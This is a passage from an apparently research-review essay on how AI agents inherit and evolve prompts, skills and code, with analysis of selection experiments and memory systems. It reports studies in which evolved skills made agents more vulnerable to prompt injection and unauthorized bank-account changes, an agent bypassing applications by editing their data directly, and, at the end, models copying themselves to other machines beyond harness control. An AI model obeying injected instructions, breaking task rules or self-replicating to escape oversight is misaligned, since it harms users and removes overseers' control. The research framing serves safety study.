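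The same is true of a language model. Given a note with the instruction to fetch every page, it may write a correct loop largely because its training data contained thousands of such loops. The note prompts the model to write the loop but contains few of the details. An experimenter who counted successful loops might wrongly conclude that the note had transmitted the whole procedure.

Sperber and his colleagues use the term "cultural attractors" for the forms that people tend to reconstruct. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, give the example of Cinderella. Nobody retells the story word for word, but the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother keep returning, perhaps because they are easy to remember. The story can therefore stay stable even though each retelling is inaccurate. Acerbi and Mesoudi contrast this with baby names. Parents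 choose from existing names and usually copy them exactly, so selection explains most of the change.

A trait that copying alone would lose can persist if some agents reconstruct it. The example with 80% retention assumed that no agent without the trait could acquire it. If 1% of their copies worked out for themselves how to fetch every page, the trait would settle at about 13% of the population instead of disappearing. In Price's equation, this gain is part of the transmission term.

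A useful trait can also arise without selection. Acerbi and Mesoudi discuss "guided variation", in which individuals change what they have learned in the same direction, perhaps by trial and error, and then pass it on. The whole population can improve this way even if nobody prefers one version over another. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* argues that if laboratory experiments can reproduce many of culture's orderly features without selection, selection may be less important to culture than the comparison with genes suggests. If a population of agents improves, researchers would likewise need to check whether selection is responsible, because agents built on one model may all be moving toward what that model already knows.

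This source of stability is weakest for the lessons that most need storing. Any competent model might rediscover paging, but it can't reconstruct a particular user's rule about deletions unless it already tends to ask before deleting. It would also struggle to reconstruct an unusual password policy or a fact about one company's database, which are more like the random scribble.

Attractors can also limit how many different traits agents can pass on. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry distinguish limited heredity, in which only a few types are possible, from unlimited heredity, in which possible types far outnumber individuals. A setting with three values has limited heredity, while ordinary text and code have unlimited heredity, since even a short paragraph can take more forms than any population could try. But if a model rewrites every note into one of a few standard lessons,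 agents can pass on little more through notes than through a setting. GPT-5.4 came close to this when it replaced its lessons for six families of puzzles with a single lesson about frames.

Sperber's position leaves open whether selection still matters when attractors are strong. Henrich and Boyd modeled a population with two attractors, which they illustrated with beliefs about the Moon. Some people see it as a being with intentions and others as a large rock, and people with a mixed view tend to end up at one of these extremes. Learners also slightly prefer to imitate people nearer one extreme. In the model, strong attraction quickly divides the population into two groups, and the weak preference then determines which group takes over. Strong attraction thus makes continuously varying beliefs behave like a gene with two variants.

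In *The role of attraction in cultural evolution*, Claidière and Sperber (2007) reply that this result depends on treating attraction as deterministic. In their model, attraction is probabilistic, and both attraction and selection affect the outcome. Probabilistic attraction seems closer to how agents behave, since the same language model can rewrite the same note differently each time. In *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014) treat selection as one of a wider family of processes. The disagreement is partly about emphasis, and Acerbi and Mesoudi conclude that the balance between copying and reconstruction has to be measured for each kind of trait.

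### Populations of inaccurate copiers

Henrich and Boyd further object to the idea that selection needs accurate copying. They argue that a population may preserve its traits well even if each individual copies badly.

In one of their models, everyone holds belief A or belief B. A learner observes ten people, misjudges each one's belief 20% of the time, and adopts whichever belief seems more common. If everyone holds A, only about 2% of learners adopt B, a tenth of the error rate for a single observation, because a learner would have to misjudge at least half of the ten people.

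Agents could do something similar by reading ten versions of a note and following the majority. This works only if the versions contain different errors. Ten copies of one model may all drop the same rule or misunderstand the same sentence, and a vote would then keep the mistake. Mixing models might therefore help. The chains that combined several small models did lose accuracy faster, but they passed on one text at a time and never took a vote.

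Following the majority also makes it harder for new ideas to spread. By Henrich and Boyd's formula, a belief held by 10% of people falls to about 6% in one round if it has no other advantage. They show that a belief can still spread if people who hold it are twice as successful and learners prefer to observe successful people. A belief that brings only a small improvement would be less likely to spread.

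Another of their models has no exact copies at all. Everyone tries to imitate the most skilled person, and most do worse, but a few do better by luck. The average skill changes as follows:

```
Δz̄ = −α + β·(0.577 + ln N)
```

Here *α* is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, *β* is how much the copies vary, and *N* is the number of learners. Skill improves if there are enough learners, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who surpasses the original. This takes 12 learners if *α* is three times *β*, and 227 if it is six times *β*. Henrich used this model to explain how people in Tasmania lost technologies after their population shrank.

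Henrich and Boyd's model allows some changes to be improvements, whereas every change in the example with 100 agents was a loss. The model also assumes that everyone then learns from the best person, so varied mistakes help. Systems such as EvoSkill and WikiSkill similarly produce several versions of a skill and keep one that scores well.

This makes the population depend heavily on recognizing the best version. Model judges often accept failed attempts, as the tests with web agents showed, and if every agent copies a version wrongly judged best, they all inherit its mistakes. Selecting by score also protects only what the score measures. If the best-scoring note on clearing out old files has lost the instruction to ask first, every agent that adopts the note will lose that instruction too.

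A population can therefore adapt without accurate copying, but only if it has many learners, strong selection and a good way to identify success. Even then, it may not keep traits that don't contribute to success.

### Whether fidelity is one thing

The calculations above treat retention as a single number, but its value depends on what counts as the same trait. Charbonneau and Bourrat (2021), in *Fidelity and the grain problem in cultural evolution*, illustrate this by classifying the same behavior from hypothetical learners in three ways. The probability that a learner matches the original is 0.33 when they divide the possible results into five classes, 0.68 when they use three classes, and 0.95 when they record only whether the trait is present.

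The file-service note has the same problem. Suppose a model shortens it to "the file service is paged; be careful with deletions". The shorter note preserves the lesson if we define the trait as knowing that the service is paged and being careful with deletions, but not if we define it as asking before every deletion.

Charbonneau (2019) distinguishes three meanings of "fidelity" in *Understanding Cultural Fidelity*. It can describe the accuracy of a single transmission event, a method's tendency to transmit a particular trait accurately, or the overall accuracy of all the ways a species learns from others. He accepts the first two meanings but doubts the third, because it assumes that each method has one degree of fidelity, that all methods can be measured on a common scale, and that fidelity doesn't depend on what is being transmitted or where.

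The compaction results support his doubts, since the same model and prompt kept nearly all the rules in one kind of history and very few in another. A single fidelity figure for prose or code would hide such differences.

For questions about selection, however, some descriptions are more useful than others. If agents that fetch every page leave more copies, fetching every page is the trait to measure, and the name of a variable inside the loop doesn't matter. A user who cares about permission needs to measure that instead, even if it has no effect on how many copies an agent leaves. The retention rate in Price's equation has to refer to a trait defined in advance.

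Charbonneau and Bourrat go further and suggest that fidelity, as researchers now use the term, describes a result that still needs explaining. This seems right for agents too. When GPT-5.4 could no longer rewrite its puzzle lessons, its accuracy rose sharply. The ban on rewriting explains the improvement, and a higher fidelity score would only be another way of reporting it.

### Where new variants come from

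Perfect copying would eventually stop evolution. If every copy in the example kept the trait, more than 99% of agents would have it after 38 generations. Selection would then have almost no effect, because the covariance in Price's equation is zero when all agents are alike, and further improvement would require new variants.

Knowledge can accumulate only if traits last long enough for someone to build on them. If an agent leaves one copy per generation, a trait survives for an average of five generations when each copy has an 80% chance of keeping it, and 100 generations when the chance is 99%. Lewis and Laland (2012) simulated this effect in human culture in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*. A group began with two simple traits, and each of the next 5,000 events added a new invention, combined two traits, modified one or lost one. A small reduction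 in the rate of loss could turn a culture that stayed simple into one that became steadily more complex. Combining existing traits mattered more than inventing new ones.

Lewis and Laland used the rate at which the whole group lost traits as a stand-in for fidelity, rather than simulating the copying itself. Their result therefore shows the value of keeping traits by any means, which could include an archive of old notes.

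Copying errors are a poor source of new variants for a complex lesson. If each of ten parts has a 20% chance of changing, a copy changes two parts on average, so an improvement in one part will often come with damage to another. Agents can avoid this problem because they can copy and edit in separate steps. A harness can copy a skill exactly, have a model change one part, test the result and keep the original in case the change fails, which is roughly what WikiSkill does.

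How useful such edits are depends on how often a small change breaks the lesson. Code looks more fragile than prose, but a small change can ruin either. Misspelling `found` once in `delete_matching` makes it crash, while a model would still understand a note with a similar typo. Changing `cursor is None` to `cursor is not None` makes the function stop after the first page of a long list. In prose, replacing "before" with "after" in "Always ask the user before deleting anything" ruins the rule, though a model might suspect a mistake.

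Models rarely make random typos, so typos are not a realistic test. The code they write usually runs and their sentences usually make sense, so the damage is more likely to be a missing condition or a vaguer instruction. The SKILL.nb experiments give some evidence about such edits. Updates broke previously working behavior more often when the system stored only code than when it stored only prose. This result comes from one system on web tasks, where a change to the page can also break code, so it doesn't establish how fragile code is in general.

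A crash at least reveals that a program is broken before other agents copy it. If a harness discards every version that crashes or fails a test, fragile code can remain accurate over many generations. A note that has become slightly too vague causes no crash or failed test that would reveal the problem. However, the harness catches only the failures that its tests detect, and `delete_matching` would pass any test that used fewer than fifty files.

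## Selection experiments on inherited prompts and inherited agent code

Researchers have begun to run selection experiments on populations of agents that inherit prompts or code. None of them measured a retention rate like the one in the 100-agent example, but they show which traits spread and how selection can favor the wrong variant.

### A market for prompts

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, had populations of 20 agents answer arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. A typical question was (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking turned off and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that come before each question.

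Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid 1 unit for each token it wrote. An agent therefore broke even at 80% accuracy in the first market and at 100 tokens per answer in the second.

When an agent's balance fell below zero, the harness removed it and picked a parent at random from the five most profitable survivors. Sonnet rewrote the parent's prompt "with variation", and a new agent started with the rewritten prompt. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts received any information about the payment rules.

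To separate selection from the effects of rewriting, the two terms in Price's equation, the researchers ran a neutral control with no payments. In each round the harness removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. The table shows averages over ten runs of each condition.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round (%) | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Final share of the leading lineage (%) |
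|---|---|---|---|
| Errors cost money | 37 to 94 | 312 to 443 | 47 |
| Tokens cost money | 37 to 10 | 309 to 160 | 93 |
| Neutral | 38 to 67 | 310 to 383 | 32 |

In the first market, late prompts included instructions to work step by step and double-check calculations. In the second, they included lines such as "You are a silent calculator". Accuracy collapsed in the second market because selection for short answers removed the written working that Sonnet needs to get these sums right. Nothing in that market rewarded wrong answers.

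Rewriting alone may account for part of the gain in the first market. Accuracy in the neutral control rose by 29 percentage points, about half the gain in that market. The rise was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.117), but Sonnet may tend to add advice about care and rigor whenever it rewrites a prompt. The second market is clearer evidence of selection because its population moved in the opposite direction from the control.

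A lineage here is all the agents descended from one of the 20 founders. In eight of the ten runs where tokens cost money, the whole final population descended from a single founder. This never happened in the neutral control, which replaced agents about as often. The 47% share is harder to compare with the control's 32%, because the first market replaced fewer than one agent per round, so lineages had less opportunity to grow by chance.

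Sonnet rewrote the entire prompt for each new agent, yet the habit of answering without working spread through the population. The habit was simple and gave agents a large advantage, so it could survive inaccurate copying. The runs were also short, with about 50 replacements in the second market, so many final agents were probably only a few generations from their founder. The experiment doesn't show whether a ten-part procedure would survive the same repeated rewriting.

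### Agents that edit their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies selection to the source code of coding agents. It starts with an archive containing one simple agent. At each step, the DGM picks a parent from the archive, favoring agents that score well on a coding benchmark and have few children. The parent edits a copy of its own code, for example to improve its file-editing tool. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive and stays there even if it scores poorly.

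With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20.0% to 50.0% over 80 steps. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Scores improved less in two ablations, one in which the original agent made all the edits and one in which the system always edited the latest version instead of choosing from the archive. These results suggest that better agents also wrote better edits, and that old versions were worth keeping.

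A child inherits an exact copy of any code it doesn't change, which is the main difference from the market experiment. But an agent's source code includes its prompts, so the DGM doesn't test inheritance through programs alone.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, used a similar method for agents that write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Each agent inherits its parent's workflow, prompts and tools, and can rewrite all of them. The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to this weight:

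```
weight = score / (1 + number of children)
```

An agent that scores 40% and has three children therefore has the same weight as one that scores 10% and has none. This weighting gives newer agents a chance to prove useful before one successful lineage takes over.

The agents could not edit the program that checked their proofs, so they could not raise their scores by weakening the check. After 15 generations, the best agent solved 45.1% of 244 held-out problems, compared with 12.7% for the original agent. Progress was uneven, and an agent from the second generation already solved 38.9%. Selection used a separate set of 76 problems, which the system made harder as the agents improved, so the agents that selection favored were not always the best on the held-out set.

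When the 76 problems stayed the same throughout, the better of the two agents tested on the held-out set solved 32.0%. Harder problems may have helped because good and very good agents get similar scores on a set that is too easy. However, each version was run only once.

### Lucky scores and wrong parents

Lean can check a proof with certainty, but an agent may find a proof on one attempt and miss it on the next. Scores on most agent benchmarks vary between attempts in the same way, so a mediocre agent can become a parent through a lucky score, even when its prompts and code are copied exactly.

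Suppose 20 variants each have a 50% chance of solving any task, and a harness tests each variant once on 50 tasks. Their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, and the best will typically be about 63%. Choosing that variant as a parent achieves nothing, because all 20 are equally good. If the harness tries every task five times, the best score will typically be about 56%, still above the true rate of 50%.

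When variants really do differ, part of the winner's lead is real and part is luck. If both ability and luck roughly follow a bell curve, the real part is:

```
expected true lead = observed lead × V / (V + E)
```

*V* is the variance of true ability among the variants, and *E* is the variance that chance adds to a score. If true ability has a standard deviation of 3 points, *V* is 9. With one attempt per task, *E* is about 50, so a variant that scores 10 points above average is expected to be only 1.5 points better than average in true ability. With five attempts per task, *E* falls to 10 and the expected advantage rises to 4.7 points. On real benchmarks, *E* is often smaller because agents always solve some tasks and never solve others.

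In *DarwinX* (August 2026), Zhang, Dai and colleagues designed a selection process around the variation in an agent's scores between repeated runs. They cite earlier measurements in which repeated runs of the same agent on SWE-bench Verified differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, often as much as a single accepted edit adds. DarwinX evolves the harness of Salesforce's agent Monet while the model stays fixed. A new version inherits its parent's prompts, skills, tools and control flow, and a model proposes an addition aimed at a task the agent fails.

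The new version must meet two conditions, each of which compares its solve rates with its parent's over several attempts:

```
net gain:  sum of all changes in solve rate  > 0
losses:    sum of the decreases alone        ≤ a small tolerance
```

A model then reads the evidence and decides whether to keep the version. Before a version can become an ancestor, DarwinX retests it on tasks that its lineage had already solved. The standard for becoming an ancestor is therefore stricter than the fairly lenient one for entering the archive.

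Retesting reduces the effect of luck, but it can't correct for a benchmark that differs from the agent's eventual work. On TerminalWorld, a set of command-line tasks, Monet evolved with Claude Opus 4.8 on 94 training tasks. Its score on the subset that guided the search rose from 50.5% to 100%. It solved 28 of the 41 tasks that played no part in selection, three more than the original harness, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.45).

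Other results were stronger. With GPT-5.5, Monet's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 75.5% to 83.2%, although the search used the same 89 tasks as the test. On WebArena-Infinity, which simulates ten web applications, Monet evolved on 300 artificial tasks and then solved 93.0% of 1,260 new ones, up from 43.5% before.

DarwinX can also merge versions that solve different tasks. On TerminalWorld, four specialized versions each solved between 24 and 27 of the held-out tasks, and a merged version solved 28. On WebArena-Infinity, the system rejected every merge it tried. The researchers tested DarwinX only as a whole, so it isn't clear how much the retests, the archive or the merging contributed.

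Selection by score can also reject a useful change, even when the score is accurate, if the change improves results only after another edit. A revised skill might read a spreadsheet correctly for the first time but still write its output in the wrong format, and so score no better than before. *SkillNEO* (Ma, Miao and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates the version an agent uses from the versions a model keeps editing, which are folders of instructions, scripts and other files. The model normally edits versions from the newest generation, even if an earlier version scored higher.

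When GPT-5.4 Mini did both the tasks and the editing, the average score on 86 SkillsBench tasks rose from 49.1% to 66.4%. Some low-scoring versions were ancestors of the ones finally chosen. The final evaluation used the same tasks as the search, so the gain doesn't show how well the skills would work on new tasks.

### Inheriting a workspace

A population can improve without any help from inheritance, because a harness can also get better results by starting many agents from scratch and keeping the best solution. Tan, Chin and Zhang (2026) included a control for this in *AGENTGA*. They tested their system, AgentGA, on 16 Kaggle competitions, in which people had competed to make the best predictions from tables of data. The paper first appeared in April, but the results here come from a later version that used the July 31 release of DeepSeek V4 Flash.

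A new AgentGA agent starts a fresh conversation with a copy of its parent's workspace, which contains code, notes, experiment records and a generated summary. It may be told to refine the parent's solution, remove parts of it to see what they contribute, or combine it with another agent's. The copy leaves out whatever the parent inherited, so a grandparent's work reaches the new agent only if the parent built it into its own files.

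AgentGA keeps three solutions at a time, each in its own slot. In every round, a new agent tries to beat the solution in each slot, and whichever solution better predicts held-back training data stays in the slot. The search lasts up to 20 rounds but stops after three without an improvement in the best score. The researchers submitted the chosen solutions to Kaggle only after all the runs had finished. The table shows the average percentage of human teams that each method outranked.

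| Method | Human teams outranked (%) |
|---|---|
| One agent in one long conversation | 61.2 |
| Fresh agents without inheritance, same stopping rule | 65.8 |
| Fresh agents without inheritance, all 20 rounds | 67.3 |
| Fresh agents with inheritance | 71.1 |

By this measure, repeated search accounts for roughly half of AgentGA's 9.9-point advantage over the single agent, and inheritance accounts for the rest. The share due to inheritance is uncertain. Inheritance added 5.4 points over the control that used the same stopping rule (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 12.3) and 3.9 points over the control that ran for all 20 rounds.

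The single agent did badly partly because it stopped early. It could run 180 experiments but ran far fewer in most competitions, with a median of 22.5 in those where it stopped early. Starting new conversations kept the search going even when agents inherited nothing.

In the AgentGA runs, agents that inherited a workspace beat the existing solution 70.7% of the time, compared with 17.8% for agents that started from scratch. This gap overstates the benefit of inheritance, because the inheriting agents began by rerunning their parent's best solution and needed only a small improvement to win.

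All agents opened their parents' summaries and experiment records, and 91.8% opened the solution code. The experiment can't show whether the prose or the code mattered more.

In at least one competition, AgentGA also selected for validation gains that didn't carry over to the competition's test data. Its validation score improved by 10% over one lineage, while the share of human teams it outranked fell from 31.5% to 26.0%. The test data came from a later period than the training data, but AgentGA validated its solutions on randomly chosen training rows. Repeating the validation doesn't reduce this kind of error, though it does reduce the effect of luck.

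### Traits outside the score

The loss of accuracy in the token market was easy to see because the researchers measured it. An agent that manages money could acquire a harmful habit in the same way while its task score improves. Li and Zhu looked for such habits in August 2026 using a simulated bank and Qwen 3.7 Flash (*Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents*).

The researchers gave three systems the same records of 22 ordinary banking tasks. SkillOpt wrote a skill document, AWM a workflow and ReasoningBank a memory bank. All three stored text for the model to read, and none produced code an agent could call. The agent then did new tasks, some with prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in data the agent reads. They repeated the whole procedure three times.

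| Inherited text | Ordinary tasks completed (%) | Read the attacker's instructions (%) | Attack succeeded (%) | Unauthorized account change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 | 82.0 | 49.6 | 58.3 |
| Skill document (SkillOpt) | 83.7 | 94.3 | 53.0 | 68.5 |
| Memory bank (ReasoningBank) | 85.9 | 80.2 | 47.4 | 59.5 |
| Workflow (AWM), original format | 31.9 | 29.9 | 19.5 | 21.7 |
| Workflow (AWM), tags removed | 75.6 | 90.9 | 57.5 | 71.4 |

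The last three columns cover only the tasks with an attack. SkillOpt's document included advice to check past transactions and related files before acting. This helped with ordinary tasks but also led the agent to read more of the attacker's text. Once it had read that text, the agent was slightly less likely to obey it than before. Unauthorized changes rose in all three repetitions and successful attacks in only two, so the evidence is stronger for the rise in unauthorized changes. ReasoningBank improved task completion even more with little change in security, so better task completion doesn't have to weaken security.

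AWM's original workflow looked safe because the agent had mostly stopped working. The workflow wrapped its commands in tags from an older web agent. Qwen copied this format and wrote commands as text, which the bank's software ignored. In 70% of runs, it called no tools. When the researchers removed only the tags, the agent worked again and attacks succeeded more often than with no inherited text.

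This audit covered only one round of learning, so it doesn't show what happens over many generations. SkillOpt kept an edit only if it passed a validation test, while the other two systems had no comparable test. The three systems also wrote and retrieved their text differently, so the results don't isolate the effect of storing a skill, a workflow or a memory.

In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (November 2026), Zhang, Shen and colleagues used GPT-5.4-nano to revise written skills through 100 steps for five small or medium-sized models, including Qwen3-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Selection depended only on success at harmless tasks, and the success rate rose by 9.6 percentage points on average. The share of runs in which the same agents took an unsafe action when given harmful requests also rose, by 4.9 points.

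The skills contained no harmful instructions. In one example from the same study, an agent without skills refused to microwave a cellphone, but it complied when given a general procedure for using a microwave. Removing the procedures from Qwen3-30B's skills reduced unsafe actions on all three benchmarks tested. However, the evolution experiment had no control with randomly chosen revisions, so some of the rise over 100 steps may come from the editing model's habits rather than selection.

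Traits that the score doesn't measure can also improve. In DarwinX's web experiment, Monet at first often bypassed the applications, for example by changing their stored data directly. As its success rate rose, the number of runs with such violations fell from 293 to 17 of the 1,260 tasks. From the new skills, Monet learned to use each application's own functions and check the result, which was more effective and within the rules. Safeguards in the harness may also have contributed to the drop.

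### Code and prose under the same selection

These experiments can't show whether code or prose is better for selection. The market used only prompts, while the DGM, DarwinX and AgentGA allowed agents to inherit both code and text. The four experiments also used different tasks, models and rules for choosing parents.

*Program-Aided Patchable Skill Evolution* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, November 2026) came closer to a direct comparison. Its system, PASE, revises spreadsheet skills over ten steps. At each step a model reads records of eight attempts and proposes an edit, which PASE accepts only if it raises the score on 40 validation tasks. The researchers used Qwen3.6-27B to run versions that stored skills as text, as programs or as both. The table shows the percentage of 280 test tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

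| Skills | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 43.8 |
| Text only | 78.9 |
| Programs only | 80.7 |
| Text and programs | 83.0 |

Programs did slightly better than text, and the combination did best. The order was the same on two other sets of tasks, but the gap between programs and text was only about five tasks out of 280. A version that updated neither the text nor the programs still solved 77.7%, so most of the gain over having no skills didn't depend on repeated revision.

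PASE's performance held up better over time when it had programs. It peaked at the sixth step and then varied little, whereas without programs it peaked at the second step and fluctuated more. This fits the idea that a model can repair one part of a program without disturbing the rest of a lesson. But each version followed a single chain of revisions, with no competing variants, and an agent could ignore a stored program and write its own code.

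The versions of PASE also learned from different experience, because after the first accepted edit each agent worked with different skills and so produced different records for the next edit. *Metis* avoided this in its oracle comparison by storing the same attempts as text and as code, but only for one generation.

A controlled test would compare two populations that differ only in whether they inherit code or prose. Both would receive the same records in every generation, and the same model would revise what they inherit. The agents that do best on the same repeated tests would become parents. A control with randomly chosen parents would show how much of the change comes from rewriting alone. No published experiment appears to have done this over many generations.

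## Which traits depend on code and which depend on prose

The small gap between text and programs in the PASE experiment is an average over many kinds of lesson, so the gap could differ greatly from one kind to another. The table compares the two forms on nine traits. As before, "stored programs" means code that an agent calls, not code that it only reads.

| Trait | In a stored program | In a prose note |
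|---|---|---|
| Exact procedure or constant | Runs the same way every time | The model has to carry it out again and may slip |
| Composed routine | New code calls old code unchanged | The model has to work through every layer itself |
| Hidden defect | Every caller repeats it, usually without seeing it | A reader may notice it, or may copy it |
| Reason | Reaches agents that edit the code but not agents that call it | Helps a reader judge new cases, until a rewrite drops it |
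| Condition of use | Works if the program can check it | Can cover unforeseen cases, but rewrites often drop it |
| Warning | Appears at the right moment, but only in foreseen cases | Covers more cases, but a reader may misapply it |
| Doubt about a source | A label that software can check | Wording such as "probably", which summaries tend to remove |
| Goal | A score to maximize, or a prompt in a text string | A description that can shift when a model rewrites it |
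| Rule of restraint | Blocks the actions it covers | Can cover any action, if the model remembers and obeys it |

Most rows summarize results from earlier experiments. The rows on reasons and goals have the least direct evidence, because few researchers have tracked either.

### What each form can express

Almost any trait can pass through either code or prose. A note can spell out an algorithm exactly, since a developer could paste all of `delete_matching` into it and a model could copy the code into a file and run it. Code can hold prose in comments, in text strings or in a prompt that the program sends to a model. The useful question is therefore what the next agent will reliably do with the stored material.

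In Li's *User as Code* experiments from June 2026, running code helped a model calculate exactly, but the model didn't need to inherit that code because it could write its own on the spot. Gemini 3 Flash answered 100 questions about sets of 20 to 500 records, such as how many international trips a user had taken in a year. It got 94% right when it read all the records and 100% when it could also run Python on them. Li's system, which had converted the records into Python objects beforehand, scored 99%.

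A text memory that retrieved the 20 best-matching sentences scored 43%. It correctly answered every question about sets of 20 records but only 15% of those about sets of 200, so it failed mainly because most of the records never reached the model.

Routines that combine several functions benefit more from stored programs than from written summaries. Suppose a routine calls three functions of five steps each. If a model carries out each step correctly 99% of the time, it completes all 15 without a mistake in 86% of attempts. A tested program completes them correctly every time until something in its environment changes.

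Hidden defects can travel in prose too, like the stray instruction to sort by price, but a reader has a chance to notice them.

The reason for a rule matters when circumstances change. Suppose the user of the file service wants to confirm deletions because a colleague once lost some files. If the service later adds a recycle bin, an agent that has been given the reason can suggest relaxing the rule, while an agent that just calls `delete_matching` will keep asking for confirmation. A developer could put the reason in a comment, which the calling agent would never see. A model that later edits the function would see it, and might then keep the `ask_user` line instead of removing it as clutter.

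Software can handle doubts about a source if a label can express them, as in AuthMem-Bench. However, if a summary takes the lowest trust level of anything in it, one untrusted web page makes the whole summary untrusted. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, suggest avoiding this by summarizing trusted and untrusted messages separately or tracking the source of each claim. Even then, a source label can't record everything in a remark like "Alice was probably promoted, but check with Bob".

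Two traits come close to belonging to only one format. Only a program can act while no model is running, because a note does nothing until a model reads it. Rules that require judgment depend on prose. For example, "never put customer secrets in logs" needs someone to judge what counts as a secret. A program can pass that judgment to a model, but the outcome then depends on how the model interprets the rule, just as it would if the rule were in a note.

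### Storing preferences as Python

Preferences seem to need prose, because people's tastes rarely fit neat categories. Li's system keeps each fact as a sentence in a log and builds Python objects from the log. These objects have fields for details such as a passport's expiry date or a drug's class. Facts that don't fit any field go into a list of text notes.

LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories, includes 30 questions about users' preferences. Li's system answered 83% of them correctly, compared with 70% for Gemini reading the full history and 87% for a memory system that stores written summaries. With so few questions, these differences mean little, but keeping a model of the user in code didn't stop the agent from using the user's preferences.

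The preferences may still have reached Gemini as prose, because the prompt also included some of the original fact sentences and passages of raw conversation. In a separate test with 300 questions about past conversations, removing the Python objects lowered accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Removing the fact sentences lowered it by 9.3 points. This suggests that ordinary recall depended more on the prose than on the Python objects, though the test wasn't specifically about preferences.

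Code helped more when the agent had to raise a problem without being asked. One of Li's programs compares a passport's expiry date with the date of each foreign trip and creates an alert if they are less than 180 days apart. The interpreter runs such checks whenever the stored facts change and puts the alerts in a short file that the agent sees at the start of every conversation. The agent raised the right alert in all 40 test scenarios with these checks and in 21 without them.

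The results don't support Li's claim that this is "a proactive capability that query-driven memory cannot provide at all". Mem0, which stores facts as text, led to the right alert in 36 of the 40 scenarios. In 20 harder scenarios, it succeeded 16 times and Li's system 17 times. These figures count missed alerts but not false ones. Li's system produced alerts more reliably with the stored checks than without them, but an agent could often produce the same alerts from prose.

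The checks also rely on an earlier interpretation. In Li's main example, a user mentions a penicillin allergy and, ten months later, a prescription for amoxicillin. In outline, the check is:

```python
if medication.drug_class == allergy.drug_class:
    raise_alert()
```

This works because a model had recorded amoxicillin's class as "penicillin". If it had written "antibiotic", the two fields would not match and the user would get no warning. Li acknowledges the general problem that "correct computation is not correct logic".

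### Written rules and enforced rules

An alert leaves the decision to the agent, whereas software can also block an action outright. Shah and Kathrotia reported in November 2026 that 84–96% of the security rules in instruction files had no matching control in the harness. The figure comes from Yan's *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) and is narrower than it may seem.

Yan collected 481 public `CLAUDE.md` files in August 2026 and extracted 4,661 lines or sentences containing words such as "must" and "never". A language model classified 870 of them as security rules. Yan asked whether Claude Code already had a built-in control that could apply each rule without extra code. Anthropic's documentation describes several such controls, including rules that deny an action or make Claude Code ask the user first, and a sandbox that limits access to files and the network.

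A control counted as a match only if it covered the whole rule, including the condition that makes the action wrong and the person who has to approve it. "Do not run rails credentials" has a match, because a deny rule can block exactly that command. "Never commit secrets or tokens" doesn't, because the built-in controls can recognize commands and file paths but can't search the committed text for secrets.

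Two security practitioners checked a sample of 180 extracted segments. By the strictest standard, an estimated 4.4% of the rules had a matching control (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.7). The share was 14.3% when a control only had to be able to target the right command, path or domain, and 16.6% by the language model's labels. The range of 84–96% without a match therefore comes mostly from different definitions of a match.

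Yan did not check whether developers had turned the controls on or protected their projects in some other way, such as with a secret scanner, so the matches don't show which rules were enforced. The study also didn't test how often Claude obeys the written rules. Its extraction method found about two-thirds of the security rules in a file, and most of the files came from recent, little-known projects.

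Some of the 84–96% of security rules that went unmatched don't depend on prose, because a developer could write programs for them. A scanner can look for passwords in a file, for instance. Others, such as "run npm publish only when cutting a release", depend on information or judgment that a simple check lacks. Yan had the language model sort the unmatched rules along these lines but did not validate the results, so the share that needs a model is unknown.

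Developers can't tell from a rule's wording whether Claude Code could enforce it, because enforceable and unenforceable rules use the same words. Yan calls `CLAUDE.md` a write-only channel because a developer who writes "never" gets no sign of whether anything will stop the agent.

The file-service user would face this problem with the rule "always ask before deleting anything". The function `delete_matching` asks before its own deletions. An ask rule would cover the shell's delete command too, but the agent could still delete files through a new script or the service's website. The written rule covers all of these routes if the model follows it. It makes sense to have software control the most dangerous actions and the note explain what the user wants everywhere else.

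Shah and Kathrotia propose a similar combination for compaction. The harness records the user's rules before the agent reads any untrusted material. After each compaction, a model checks whether the summary still contains every rule. If a rule is missing, ordinary code either blocks the summary or repairs it.

Shah and Kathrotia tested a harness with checks on many kinds of transfer in 120 normal runs and 120 runs with deliberate faults. Fixed checks caught 91.7% of the faults, missing only rules that a paraphrase had dropped. Adding model-based checks raised this to 98.3%, with no false alarms. Shah and Kathrotia chose the faults themselves, so the harness could do worse on real failures.

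### What researchers have observed about self-copying agents

Developers can restore a lost rule as long as they control the harness, but an agent that copied itself without permission could escape that control. Its programs might then pass from copy to copy unchanged while the rules meant to restrain it gradually disappeared from its summaries.

Researchers have observed parts of this scenario. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026) demonstrated that several models could copy themselves and the software they need to run to another machine, and that the copies could do the same. The paper does not show that agents in ordinary use would try to copy themselves.

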